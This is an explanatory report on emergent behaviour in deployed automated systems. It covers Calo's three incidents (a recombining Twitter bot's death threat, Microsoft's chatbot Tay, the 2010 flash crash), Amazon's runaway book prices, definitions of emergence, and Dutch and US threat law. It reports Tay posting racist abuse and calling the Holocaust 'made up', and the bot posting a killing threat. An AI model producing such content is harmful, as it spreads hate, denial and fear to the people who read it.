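# Emergent behaviour in deployed automated systems: a threatening Twitter bot, a chatbot that denied the Holocaust, and the 2010 flash crash

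## Three incidents and the question they raise

Emergent behaviour in an automated system is behaviour that no one specified and that arises when the system's parts interact with each other, with data or with people. Traffic jams are a familiar example from outside computing. Each driver keeps a distance and brakes when the car ahead brakes, and on a busy road this produces a jam that nobody intended. Software in public use can produce similar effects, and when they cause harm, people ask who should have foreseen it and who should pay. In 2018 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, offered three incidents as evidence that such effects were already occurring.

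In February 2015 Dutch police questioned a programmer, Jeffry van der Goot, about a tweet from his bot, a program that posts automatically. The bot made new sentences by joining random pieces of his past tweets. According to Splinter's *After Twitter bot makes death threat, its owner gets questioned by police*, one sentence sounded like a death threat and mentioned an upcoming event in Amsterdam. Van der Goot deleted the bot at the police's request.

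Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets*, Tay was meant for research on “conversational understanding” and learned from the people who wrote to it. Within a day it was posting racist abuse. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied “It was made up”, as quoted in JTA's *Microsoft pulls tweeting robot after it expresses admiration for Hitler* (2016). Microsoft took it offline.

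The third incident, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, involved many firms' trading programs rather than a single system. Each program was there to buy, sell or limit losses for its owner. That afternoon, the main American share indexes fell by more than 5% within five minutes and then began to climb back. In the market for share-index futures (contracts whose value follows an index), prices rebounded after an automatic five-second halt in trading, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and SEC.

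### Calo's column

Calo brought the three incidents together in an opinion column, *Is the law ready for driverless cars?*, in the May 2018 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a professional society for computer scientists. The column's abstract reads, in full, "Yes, with one big exception."

The column first explains the "yes". Calo teaches torts, the law of civil wrongs, and thinks American judges have dealt with stranger machines than driverless cars. They have ruled that a salvage company can gain exclusive possession of a wreck by sending down a robot submarine, and that a robot made to resemble someone can infringe that person's publicity rights. When a product that is supposed to carry people safely crashes instead, courts hold the builder liable. Calo admits that some borderline questions are hard, such as how much safer than human drivers the cars have to be, and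 who is responsible when either the person or the car could have intervened. There is presumably also a limit to how much responsibility a manufacturer can shift onto owners who accepted the terms of service. But lawyers are used to difficulties of this kind. Disputes about who was in control "have come up time and again, and the courts sort them out", Calo told the Los Angeles Times (2018). The column also dismisses the popular puzzle about which pedestrians a car should choose to kill, because it assumes a car that can't avoid the crash but can weigh the victims' lives in an instant.

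The exception is harm of a kind that nobody could foresee. Calo imagines a hybrid car designed with the goal of greater fuel efficiency and some freedom to experiment with how it runs. About a month after release, the software in one car detects that the car performs better if it starts the day with a full battery. It therefore runs the petrol engine overnight in the garage, and the exhaust kills everyone in the house. The designers had thought about collisions and about passengers stranded with an empty tank, but not about carbon monoxide. Calo worries that the family might have no one to hold to account, a prospect he calls “victims without perpetrators”, because courts usually limit liability to the kinds of harm a defendant could foresee.

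Calo told the story slightly differently in *The Courts Can Handle the Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*, which he adapted from the column for the online magazine Slate in March 2018, the week an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In this version, the owners forget to plug the car in and the engine makes up for the missing charge, according to a summary in Electronic Design's *Professor says law is ready for first-generation robotic vehicles* (2018). The change looks small but probably weakens the example, because any designer can expect owners to forget to plug in their cars, and a careful one would ask what the software does next.

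Calo cites the Twitter bot, Tay and the flash crash to show that the problem is not confined to imaginary cars. The column covers all three in one paragraph, cites one news article for each, and does not argue that any of them meets a definition of emergence. Some of the details are imprecise. Calo writes that the bot threatened a fashion show and that the organisers called the police, but the column's source, a Splinter article, mentions only an “event” and does not report who called. Calo also writes that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, dropped 10% “within minutes”. By the regulators' figures, the Dow's lowest point was about 9% below the previous day's close, and part of that loss had built up before the sudden plunge. These discrepancies do not undermine the argument, which needs only that software in public use had surprised the people behind it.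 The column gives reason to look into the three cases, but it is not an adequate account of them.

In a reader's reply to Calo, *Teach the Law (and the AI) ‘Foreseeability’*, McDonald (2018) agreed that courts would cope in the end but doubted that they would do so soon. After an accident, it may be impossible to find out why the software acted as it did, especially if the manufacturer treats the code as a trade secret, and courts in different places may rule differently on similar facts. Calo conceded in a published answer that “we cannot know how AI will be deployed in practice”. But the two were talking about different kinds of ignorance, since McDonald was mainly concerned with explaining a decision after the event. The garage story is about what the designers could have expected beforehand, and it would be just as troubling if the car had kept a perfect log of its reasons.

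### Rules and learning

An algorithm is a procedure with steps definite enough for a machine to carry out. The term covers both long division and the programs that trade shares, and an algorithm need not be intelligent. For this report, where the steps come from matters more.

In the simpler arrangement, a person writes the rules. An investor may leave a stop-loss order with a broker, which is a standing instruction to sell a holding if its price drops to, say, $20. Anyone who reads that rule knows what it will do, but many such rules together can surprise people by producing a cascade of sales that no single rule specifies. If one investor's order is set at $20, another's at $19.50 and a third's at $19, the first sale may push the price down far enough to trigger the second, which may trigger the third. The CFTC and SEC staffs listed a chain reaction of this kind among the possible reasons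 why some shares fell so much further than the rest of the market.

In the other arrangement, a person writes a procedure for learning, and the detailed behaviour comes from data. For example, a programmer building a junk mail filter could write the rule “discard any message containing the word *lottery*”. Alternatively, the programmer could have the filter give every word a number, add up the numbers for the words in a message, and discard the message if the total passes some threshold. The filter starts with arbitrary numbers and works through thousands of messages that people have already sorted. After each mistake, it slightly adjusts the numbers for the words in that message to bring the total closer to the right answer. *Lottery* might end up at plus three and *meeting* at minus two. The finished filter may well discard a letter from a charity that lottery money supports, although no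 line of the code concerns charities. To find out why, the programmer has to look at the numbers and the messages that produced them.

Developers train and test many learning systems, then release a fixed version that no longer learns. Ingram (2016) described Tay as an experiment in “real-time machine learning”, which means that its behaviour could keep changing after testing in response to what users sent it. In its first explanation, Microsoft also described Tay as still learning: “As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate.”

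Calo's examples fall on both sides of this distinction. The imaginary car learns, and the column's general warning is about “adaptive systems”, but of the three real examples only Tay clearly fits that description. The Amsterdam bot shuffled a store of old tweets, and nothing in the reports suggests that it improved or changed its method. Trading programs can follow fixed instructions and still take part in a crash. So if the three incidents have something in common, it is not machine learning.

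### Who built it, who ran it, and what the law can ask of them

The developer of a system is the person or company that builds it or its underlying model. The operator is the person or company that puts the system into use under their own name or account. Microsoft was both for Tay. Tech Monitor reported that a student using the name Wxcafe had written the Amsterdam bot. Van der Goot, though a software developer by trade, was the bot's operator, and the police visited him. With present-day chatbots, one company often trains the model and another offers it to customers under its own brand.

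There is no such short list for the flash crash. Dozens of firms wrote or ran trading programs, and the exchanges wrote the rules under which those programs traded with one another. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a member of the futures regulator, summed up the official inquiry by saying that “there was no one culprit”, but in the same statement singled out one firm's automated selling as the moment when the markets “went into shock”.

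The consequences for an operator or developer depend on whether the case is civil or criminal. In a civil case, the person who suffered the harm sues, usually for money, and must show that the claim is more likely true than not. The claim is often negligence, meaning that the defendant caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. For some activities and products, the law imposes strict liability, under which the defendant must pay even without proof of carelessness or bad intent. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, the penalty may be prison, and the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious crimes, that includes proving a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*), such as intent, knowledge or recklessness.

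The police who questioned van der Goot were concerned with a possible crime. A person who makes a threat ordinarily means it, or at least knows they are making it, but here nobody had chosen the words. “Threatened” and “denied” are convenient verbs for describing what the bot and Tay posted, but they suggest an intent that neither program could have. Calo's column deals instead with civil liability, where intent matters much less and the difficulty is whether anyone could have foreseen the harm.

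### Whether it was emergent, and whether anyone could have known

Calo's list raises two questions. The first is whether the three incidents were emergent in any exact sense, or whether “emergent” here just means that software went wrong. The second is whether the people responsible could have anticipated the incidents.

Whether a behaviour is emergent and whether it is surprising are separate questions, although unplanned events tend to be surprising. A rush-hour jam is emergent, yet every commuter expects it. A misplaced decimal point in a price list may surprise the shop that published it, but it is not emergent, because the whole fault is in one line that someone typed. Showing that nobody specified a behaviour therefore does not excuse the people who released the system, since they may have had good reason to expect something like it.

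Whether designers could have foreseen “something of the kind” depends on how the accident is described. In Calo's garage, the designers did not foresee that the software would start the engine at night, but it is common knowledge that an engine running in a closed garage can kill. The accident looks foreseeable when described by its result, but not when described by the steps that led to it. Which description to use is still disputed. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects developers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human oversight, to argue in court that the particular causal path to an injury was too novel or complex for anyone to predict. The same choice arises with Tay. Hardly anyone could have predicted the sentence “It was made up”, but it was much easier to predict that strangers on Twitter would try to get something offensive out of a new chatbot.

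The answers may also differ between cases, because the three mechanisms have little in common. Random recombination produced the Amsterdam tweet. Van der Goot could in principle have reread everything that went into the bot, but a thousand fragments make nearly a million ordered pairs, too many for anyone to read in advance. Tay's posts depended on what its users chose to send it, so predicting its behaviour partly meant predicting theirs. In the flash crash, the programs reacted to prices that other programs had just moved. A firm could have tested its own trading software for a year and learned little about that afternoon, because its tests would not have included its competitors' software.

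## What counts as emergent behaviour

Philosophers, engineers and lawyers use the word "emergent" in slightly different ways. Philosophers mostly ask whether facts about a whole follow from facts about its parts, engineers ask why a system fails when each of its components works, and lawyers ask who should pay for the damage. A bookselling mishap from 2011 is a good example for comparing their definitions, because outsiders could work out the rules behind it almost exactly.

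### Two sellers and a book about flies

In the spring of 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic by Peter Lawrence. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, while the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes reloading the page for days until the pattern became clear. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives the same two rules, rounded to 99.83% and 127%.

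Each rule makes some sense by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted it to be the cheapest new one by a tiny margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy. It had far more customer ratings than most sellers, so a cautious buyer might pay extra to deal with it, and bordeebook would then buy the book elsewhere to fill the order. The 27% markup would cover that purchase.

Suppose that bordeebook's price starts at $100. Profnath moves to $99.83, and bordeebook responds with 1.270589 × $99.83, or $126.84. One full round therefore multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, which is about 1.2684, a rise of roughly 27%. After *n* rounds:

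price = $100 × 1.2684ⁿ

Starting from $100, the price passes $1,000 after ten rounds and $1 million after 39. It takes about 52 rounds, or a little over seven weeks at one round a day, to reach $23,698,655.93, where the real price peaked on 18 April. The $100 is only an illustration, since Eisen did not see the beginning of the climb, but the later part can be checked. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the more expensive copy's price when the laboratory first saw it as $2,198,177.95. Ten rounds from that price come within $50 of the peak.

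This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as its input, so an effect can grow or shrink itself. Prices rise if the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. Had bordeebook added 0.1% instead of 27%, the product would have been slightly below 1 and both prices would have drifted down. The break-even markup is about 0.17%, which nobody could work out from bordeebook's rule alone because it depends on profnath's.

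The price stopped climbing when someone noticed. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Even after this reset, if both sellers had kept their rules, the price would have started climbing again and passed its old peak after about 51 rounds.

### Strong and weak emergence

The philosophical literature is largely about minds and living things. In the 1920s the British philosopher C. D. Broad argued that some wholes have properties that nobody could deduce, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts taken separately or in other combinations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes his account as the most developed version of a view then current in Britain.

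Philosophers now call this strong emergence. *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), by the philosopher David Chalmers, defines a high-level phenomenon as strongly emergent when truths about it are "not deducible even in principle from truths in the low-level domain". His later chapter, *Strong and weak emergence* (2006), as quoted by Closer to Truth, keeps the distinction between strong and weak emergence and requires that the high-level phenomenon also arise from the low-level domain. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. The argument is that a colour-blind scientist could know every physical fact about the brain and still be unable to deduce what it is like to see red.

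Someone could in principle recompute everything a pricing program or a Twitter bot did from its code, stored data, outside inputs and any random numbers it drew. If software incidents are emergent, it is only in a weaker sense than the one just described.

In Chalmers's weaker sense, a phenomenon is emergent when truths about it are "unexpected given the principles governing the low-level domain". One of Chalmers's examples, borrowed from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, is an operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users. That limit follows from how the system works, but it isn't part of the design. In a 1990 note attached to the 2002 paper, Chalmers describes this broader form of emergence as covering interesting properties that lie outside the designer's goals. The price of the fly book fits that description well, since neither seller was aiming for $23 million.

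The drawback of this definition is that people expect different things. Chalmers accepts this and calls emergence "a psychological property". But then the same traffic jam could be emergent for a visitor and not for a commuter, and the definition can't distinguish emergence from surprise.

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defines emergence in a way that does not depend on what anyone expects. He starts with a system *S* made up of small parts and a rule *D*, the "microdynamic", that determines how the states of the parts change from one moment to the next. The system's external conditions are its starting state and whatever later reaches it from outside. A property *P* of the whole system is weakly emergent if and only if it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation". Simulation here means applying *D* step by step and seeing whether *P*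 appears. If a formula allows someone to skip the steps, *P* is not weakly emergent.

Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a game without players devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell on a grid is alive or dead, and the same rule applies to every cell at each step: a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. It is easy to work out that a block of four living cells never changes, because each has three living neighbours. It is much harder to predict what happens to a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino, which spreads irregularly, leaving debris and throwing off small clusters that travel away across the grid. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow for ever except to let it run. It settles down after 1,103 steps.

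Bedau argues that the need to simulate has nothing to do with human limitations, since even an impossibly fast calculator would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that other philosophers, including Jessica Wilson, have objected that the definition can only be about what we know, not about how things are. The dispute hardly matters for released software, because a developer who has no shortcut today has to run the program, even if someone finds a shortcut next year.

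The fly book's price does not strictly meet Bedau's definition of weak emergence, because the formula above gives the price after 52 rounds without calculating the previous 51. But each seller had only half of the formula, so neither could have written it. Bedau mentions a looser version of weak emergence, for properties that someone could derive without simulation but only in more steps than a human could grasp. The sellers' difficulty was more ordinary, because they lacked information that was on someone else's computer.

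That difficulty is common enough in deployed systems to justify a practical reading of the term. On this reading, a system-level property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and rules but people can in practice find it only by running or simulating the system. The fly book case meets this definition, at least from the sellers' point of view. Eisen found the pattern by watching the two programs run.

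### When every component works

In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul defines emergent behaviour as unexpected behaviour of complex systems that is "not easily predictable from the behavior of their components". He calls the unwanted kind "emergent misbehavior" and argues for research into its causes and better tools to anticipate, detect and diagnose it. One of his examples is London's Millennium Footbridge. When it opened in 2000, people adjusted their steps to a slight sideways sway, which made the sway worse. Nobody was walking improperly, and the bridge was strong enough for their weight.

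Students at Brown University who reviewed Mogul's paper for a seminar questioned whether emergent behaviour is more than a grand name for bugs. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, points out that ants and drivers act without any view of the whole, whereas software usually has an architect who can see all of it. On this view, an architect who fails to predict what the system will do has simply built a buggy one. James Tavares, another reviewer, responded to many of Mogul's examples by thinking "that's a bad design; someone should fix that bug". He also suspected that the category would shrink as programmers learned to avoid the mistakes of earlier generations.

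The objection is good when a single company designs the whole system. It is weaker for the fly book, because no one designed the whole system. Amazon ran the marketplace, but two separate businesses chose the pricing rules, and each program followed its owner's instructions. By contrast, someone can find an ordinary bug, like a misplaced decimal point, by examining one program alone.

An event can be emergent and also involve a design mistake. Eisen notes that neither program had a "sanity check" on the prices it produced, and an engineer might reasonably call the missing limit a bug in both. The price rose because the two programs interacted, and without a limit nothing stopped it.

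John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, gives a useful account of how components that work correctly can fail together, though he is more sceptical about the term "emergence". In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, he suspects that "emergence" in this setting is "more glitter than substance" and thinks that most of these failures are probably just unexpected. He describes two ways they can still happen after careful checking.

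Engineers sometimes forget to specify a property they need. They verify every property on their list, and then the system fails in a way the list didn't cover. Profnath's owner presumably wanted the lowest price among new copies, and got it every day, but hadn't specified that the price should stay below $1,000.

The other is that engineers overlook an interaction. They check that components A and B together do one job and that A and C together do another. When all three are connected, some behaviour of C disturbs the way A and B work together, and the first job fails even though each component behaves correctly. Rushby says this is why the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

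Rushby attributes all of this to ignorance of what people will care about, what the components can do, or how they interact. That seems right, but it doesn't make the idea of emergence useless, because the kind of ignorance matters. Inspecting a single component more carefully can show what it does, but even the most thorough inspection may not show how it will interact with the others.

Emergence also differs from chaos, in which a tiny change to the starting conditions leads to a very different result. Another of the Brown reviewers thought this distinction important. Emergent misbehaviour can appear across a broad range of starting conditions. The fly book, for example, would have become absurdly expensive whether it started at $36 or $360. Bedau considers chaos one source of weak emergence, but far from the only one.

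### "Emergence" in legal writing

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) named emergence as one of three qualities that would make robots difficult for the law, along with embodiment, which allows software to do physical harm, and "social valence", people's tendency to respond to robots as if they were alive. Calo uses emergence to mean "unpredictably useful behavior", which many roboticists are trying to achieve. It lets an engineer set a goal without writing out every step, and the machine may find a method that no person would have thought of. Gillette, for instance, reportedly fed design parameters into a program called a "Creativity Machine" and got a patentable improvement to a toothbrush.

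The emphasis on usefulness comes from the science writer Steven Johnson, whose book *Emergence* (2001) deals with ants, brains, cities and software. In a passage quoted by ADTmag (2002), he describes simple elements that organise themselves into "more intelligent, more adaptive higher-level behavior". An ant colony is the standard example. Each ant follows a few simple rules, and the colony accomplishes tasks that look planned.

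Much of the literature Calo was addressing called this capacity "autonomy". Calo avoids the word because it suggests that a robot decides how to act. He writes that "little is gained, and much is arguably lost" by pretending that the robots of the time had anything like intent. The choice of word probably matters more in law than in engineering. Saying that a robot decided to hurt someone presents the robot as the culprit and makes it easy to forget the people who built and deployed it.

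Calo's definition fits the article's own examples badly. One is the flash crash, which wasn't useful to most of the people caught up in it. Another is a Twitter account that Stephen Colbert's television programme set up in 2013. The account automatically put the names of Fox News personalities into film reviews, and one tweet seemed to accuse a presenter of taking communion while drunk. The program swapped names but didn't learn, and it had little of the complexity that Johnson had in mind. Elsewhere Calo allows for "unfortunate" results as well as useful ones, which is presumably the broader idea behind the later column. But a definition that drops usefulness and requires only unpredictability is far too broad, because it would also cover rolling a pair of dice.

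Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, replied to Calo in the same year in *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015). He agrees that "emergence" is a better word than "autonomy" but does not think that a technology has essential qualities for lawyers to discover. He argues that the features that stand out depend on how people use the technology, which changes over time. Thirty years earlier, people might have said that the essence of a mobile phone was making calls away from home. The features that stand out to lawyers also depend on which problems existing law already handles. If courts had an obvious way to deal with injuries by robots, lawyers would have little reason to care that robots are unpredictable, even if engineers or philosophers found it interesting.

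For law, then, emergence is "the problem of who we will hold responsible for what code does". Balkin traces unpredictability to other sources besides complicated or learning algorithms. Many people may have worked on a program in layers, other companies may have added to it, and updates may arrive over the internet without the user's knowledge. Balkin also includes ordinary bugs, which makes this idea of emergence much wider than Bedau's or Mogul's.

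Balkin is probably right about what matters to someone who has been hurt. A person with a broken leg has no reason to care whether a strange interaction or one bad line of code caused it. But the definition does not help much in finding out what happened. It may be hard to say who is responsible for an accident because an interaction between programs caused it, or just because somebody failed to keep the logs.

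Balkin's most useful contribution here may be his warning that owners will play emergence down when a system produces something valuable and play it up when the system does harm. A company whose program writes songs might call the program a tool and claim the rights when a song sells, but say that the program is unpredictable and nobody told it to copy when a song turns out to copy someone else's. Balkin adapts an old saying, "success has a thousand fathers; failure is an orphan". A defendant's statement that some behaviour was emergent is therefore weak evidence that it was. Better evidence would be the rules, the data and the record of which programs or people were responding to which, since those are the same whether the result made money or lost it.

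### Randomness, misuse and "emergent abilities"

Random behaviour is easy to confuse with emergent behaviour, because in both cases nobody chose the particular result. Calo mentions a bot by the artist Darius Kazemi that buys random items on Amazon. Kazemi does not know what will arrive, but did decide that the bot should pick at random from what Amazon sells, so every parcel is the kind of result Kazemi intended, and no interaction is needed to explain it. The price of the fly book did result from an interaction and, as far as anyone can tell, involved no randomness. Anyone who knew both pricing rules could have predicted the next price to within a few dollars.

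Misuse is different because somebody wanted the result. Eisen and others who heard about the two sellers soon began to think about ways to exploit them. If a third seller had used a fake listing to push the other two prices up, profnath and bordeebook would have been just as surprised, but the behaviour would not have been emergent. The "no one" in "no one specified it" has to include outsiders and users. Some cases will be mixed, with people pushing a system in a general direction and the system doing something even they did not expect.

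Researchers who study large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, use "emergent" in another way. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On simple arithmetic problems, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the numbers in a model that are set during training.

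Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten symbols long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each symbol right half the time, and its errors are independent, it will score 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. At 80% accuracy per symbol it will score 11%, and at 95% it will score 60%. The model may be improving steadily even though its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

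This explanation has held up well for many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, and smoother scoring did not remove the effect. There is good evidence that scoring can make progress look like a sudden leap, but some leaps may still be real.

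Either way, the dispute is about what changes between a smaller model and a larger one, so it can't settle whether a released system's behaviour was emergent. If a developer hoped a chatbot would learn to add and it did, its addition is not unspecified behaviour, however suddenly the ability appeared. "Emergent misalignment" is a separate term for a model becoming broadly harmful after further training on a narrow set of examples.

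### Four questions for the cases

The definitions leave four questions to ask about each of Calo's incidents:

1. Did anyone specify the behaviour?
2. Does the behaviour belong to one part of the system, or to an interaction?
3. Could running the system have revealed it?
4. Was this kind of outcome expectable, even if the particular instance was not?

Emergent behaviour must come from an interaction and must also be unspecified, because many interactions do exactly what their designers planned. The fly book case meets both conditions.

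The question about running the system comes from Bedau. A helpful answer includes what someone would have had to run, and with what else connected, as well as a yes or no. Tested against a fixed price of $100, profnath's program would have moved to $99.83 and stayed there, and bordeebook's would have stopped at about $127. When the two programs are connected, the price doubles in three rounds. Testing them together would have been easy, but only for someone who had both programs or thought to write a stand-in for the missing one.

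An outcome was expectable if the people involved could have prepared for it. Courts ask a related question about foreseeable harm. As with the car in Calo's garage, the answer depends on how the outcome is described. The description has to be broad enough to act on and narrow enough to be informative, and "something might go wrong" is true of every program. For the fly book, a fair description would be "a price far above what anyone would pay". That was expectable because a price set as a multiple of another price, with no upper limit, can rise as far as the other price does, and even a seller who had never heard of feedback loops could have set a maximum of $500.

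## The Twitter bot that threatened an event in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam bot was the simplest of the systems on Calo's list, and it did the least harm. Most of what is known about it comes from tweets that its owner, Jeffry van der Goot, posted on 11 February 2015, which The Daily Dot collected. After an "internet detective" found the threat, the police came to van der Goot's home and wanted him to explain it and remove the account. Explaining it was awkward because the bot had posted the threat in a reply to another bot. Van der Goot did not blame the police for taking the tweet seriously.

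Van der Goot was deliberately vague about the wording, but the press soon reported it. The Guardian quoted the sentence as "I seriously want to kill people", according to Elezea's *Bots and the law*, and Slate reported that it referred to a fashion event in Amsterdam. The English may be a translation, since van der Goot told the bot's programmer that "it was in Dutch". Naked Security's *Robot tweets “I seriously want to kill people”, prompts police response* identifies the account as @jeffrybooks, which van der Goot had declined to name.

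In *Is the law ready for driverless cars?*, Calo writes that the organisers of a fashion show called the police, citing an article of 15 February by the journalist Kashmir Hill rather than Splinter's first short report. The event probably was a fashion show, but the organisers probably didn't call the police. Van der Goot credited the detective with finding the tweet, and Tech Monitor also reported that the police found it themselves. The police were certainly looking at social media by then, as *Social Media Surveillance in Nederland* quotes a Dutch police planning document from 2013 that describes daily online monitoring.

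Techdirt's *Twitter Bot 'Issues' Death Threat, Police Investigate* calls the tweet a "bomb threat" and says that the police ordered its removal, but neither detail matches what van der Goot wrote. None of these reports quotes the police, so the only evidence they give for the visit is van der Goot's account. Splinter said at the time that it might be a hoax.

### How a recombining bot works

Wxcafe, the student who wrote the software, was Clément Hertling, who lived in Paris. Many bots that recombine old tweets use a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state and not on how the process got there. Their makers often call them "_ebooks" bots. PyPI's *Create markov chain ("_ebooks") accounts on Twitter* describes a software library for building them, which needs an archive of several thousand lines to give decent results. The name @jeffrybooks suggests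 that van der Goot's bot belonged to this family, but Hertling's code may have cut up the tweets in some other way. The example here is therefore only an illustration, and its three source tweets are invented:

- I seriously want to sleep
- I want to kill this bug
- Long meetings kill people

The program first records which words follow which, and how often.

| Current word | Possible next words |
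|---|---|
| (start) | I (2/3), Long (1/3) |
| I | seriously (1/2), want (1/2) |
| seriously | want |
| want | to |
| to | sleep (1/2), kill (1/2) |
| kill | this (1/2), people (1/2) |
| Long | meetings |
| meetings | kill |
| this | bug |
| sleep, bug, people | (end) |

To write a tweet, it picks an opening word at random, looks up that word, picks one of the words that can follow, and carries on until it reaches an end. The probability of "I seriously want to kill people" is the product of the choices along the way:

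2/3 × 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12

"I want to kill people" has the same probability, so one tweet in six reads as a threat, although none of the original tweets did. The program keeps no record of the subject, so it can follow a tweet about a software bug as far as the word *kill* and then continue with words from a tweet about meetings.

In these three tweets, *to kill* is followed only by *this*, so a chain that looks at the last two words can't produce either threat. But an archive of several thousand tweets may well contain "to kill people", perhaps in a complaint about a video game, and the chain could then produce a threat. Looking back further makes the sentences more fluent, but also more likely to be copies of the original tweets, which are less amusing than new sentences.

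In a large archive, most words can be followed by many different words, so threats are much rarer than one in six. Suppose that one tweet in 20,000 reads as a threat and that the bot posts 30 tweets a day. It would then post a threat about once every 22 months on average. The chance of at least one within two years is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)²¹⁹⁰⁰, or about 67%. A thousand such bots would post about three threats every two days. The rate is a guess, but anyone who runs a bot for years should expect it to post some very unlikely sentences.

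### Chance or emergence

Nobody specified the sentence, so it passes the first of the four tests for emergent behaviour. Whether it came from an interaction is less clear. The threat depended on how the fragments combined, and van der Goot protested that he had said the words but "not with meaning and in that order". Still, if the program was a Markov chain, it joined the fragments at random, and anyone with its table of probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular sentence by multiplying a few of them. That would make the bot more like a pair of dice than like the two booksellers' programs, each of which responded to the other's price.

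The other bot may have supplied the target. Tech Monitor reported that the tweet responded to an event the other bot had written about. If Hertling's program took the event's name from that message, two programs together turned a vague remark about killing people into a threat against a particular gathering. Van der Goot himself tweeted only that the post was a reply and mentioned an event. On that evidence, the incident was mostly chance, with perhaps a little emergence in the choice of target.

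Van der Goot could have found the problem by generating 100,000 sentences in private and searching them for violent words. At the rate assumed above, he would have found about five threats. This kind of outcome was also foreseeable. Naked Security reported that he told the Guardian "it is possible that something bad can come out of it", though he objected that nobody should treat a program's random output as its owner's speech.

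Other bot makers already took precautions. Darius Kazemi, who made the bot that shops at random on Amazon, told Motherboard about a list of hateful terms that Kazemi's bots would not post. Van der Goot thought such a blacklist would be useless in practice. In the three-tweet example, a filter that blocked *kill* would stop both threats, but it would also discard two-thirds of the bot's output, and three-quarters of the discarded tweets would be harmless. It would also miss a threat to burn the building down. But even a crude filter would have been worth having, because a joke account loses almost nothing by discarding harmless sentences.

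### Threats that nobody means

Someone on the way to the fashion event who saw the tweet would have read a sentence about killing people. They might not have known that a program wrote it, and could reasonably have been afraid. Whether the tweet was also a crime depends on the state of mind of whoever was responsible for it.

Article 285 of the Dutch Criminal Code makes it a crime to threaten people with certain serious offences, including killing them. In 2015 the usual maximum sentence was two years in prison. The prosecutor has to prove intent, which in Dutch law includes knowingly accepting a considerable chance that something will happen, even without wanting it to.

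The Middelburg District Court applied this idea to Twitter on 28 June 2012. The defendant had tweeted about buying an AK-47 and opening fire on a town square in the style of Alphen aan den Rijn, where a gunman had killed six people four months before the tweet. The court reasoned that anyone who posts this publicly so soon after a massacre knowingly accepts a considerable chance that strangers will read it and be frightened. It rejected the defence that the tweets were absurd humour, because nothing in their text or context made that clear. It sentenced the defendant to 60 hours of community service and two months in prison, suspended. Artistic form does not necessarily protect a defendant either. *Dutch Musician Ordered to Remove Music Video from YouTube* (Kannekens, 2015) reports that a court in The Hague convicted a musician in November 2014 of threatening the politician Geert Wilders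 in a music video.

Both of those defendants knew what they were publishing, whereas van der Goot presumably learned of the sentence only after the bot had posted it. To prove intent, a prosecutor would have had to show that van der Goot knew there was a considerable chance of the bot threatening someone and accepted that risk. A one-in-20,000 chance is not considerable, but a two-in-three chance over two years might be, and it is not obvious which period a court should count. Few people calculate this risk for a joke account. Leaving the tweet online after the police visit would have been different, because that would have been a deliberate decision.

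In the United States, the question is whether the sentence was a "true threat", which the constitutional right to free speech does not protect. The writer in Slate thought this was "likely a stretch" because true threats require intent and the bot chose its words at random. The Supreme Court later addressed the speaker's state of mind in *Elonis v. United States*, decided in June 2015. A man had posted violent lyrics about his estranged wife on Facebook, and the jury convicted him after the judge told them to consider how a reasonable person would expect others to take the posts. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because that instruction would allow a jury to convict someone who had merely been careless. It did not decide whether recklessness would be enough.

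*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) settled that point. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of unwanted messages to a singer. The Court held that the Constitution requires the state to prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Under this rule, a bot's owner who never thought about threats would go free, but one who kept the bot running after deleting three threats might be convicted.

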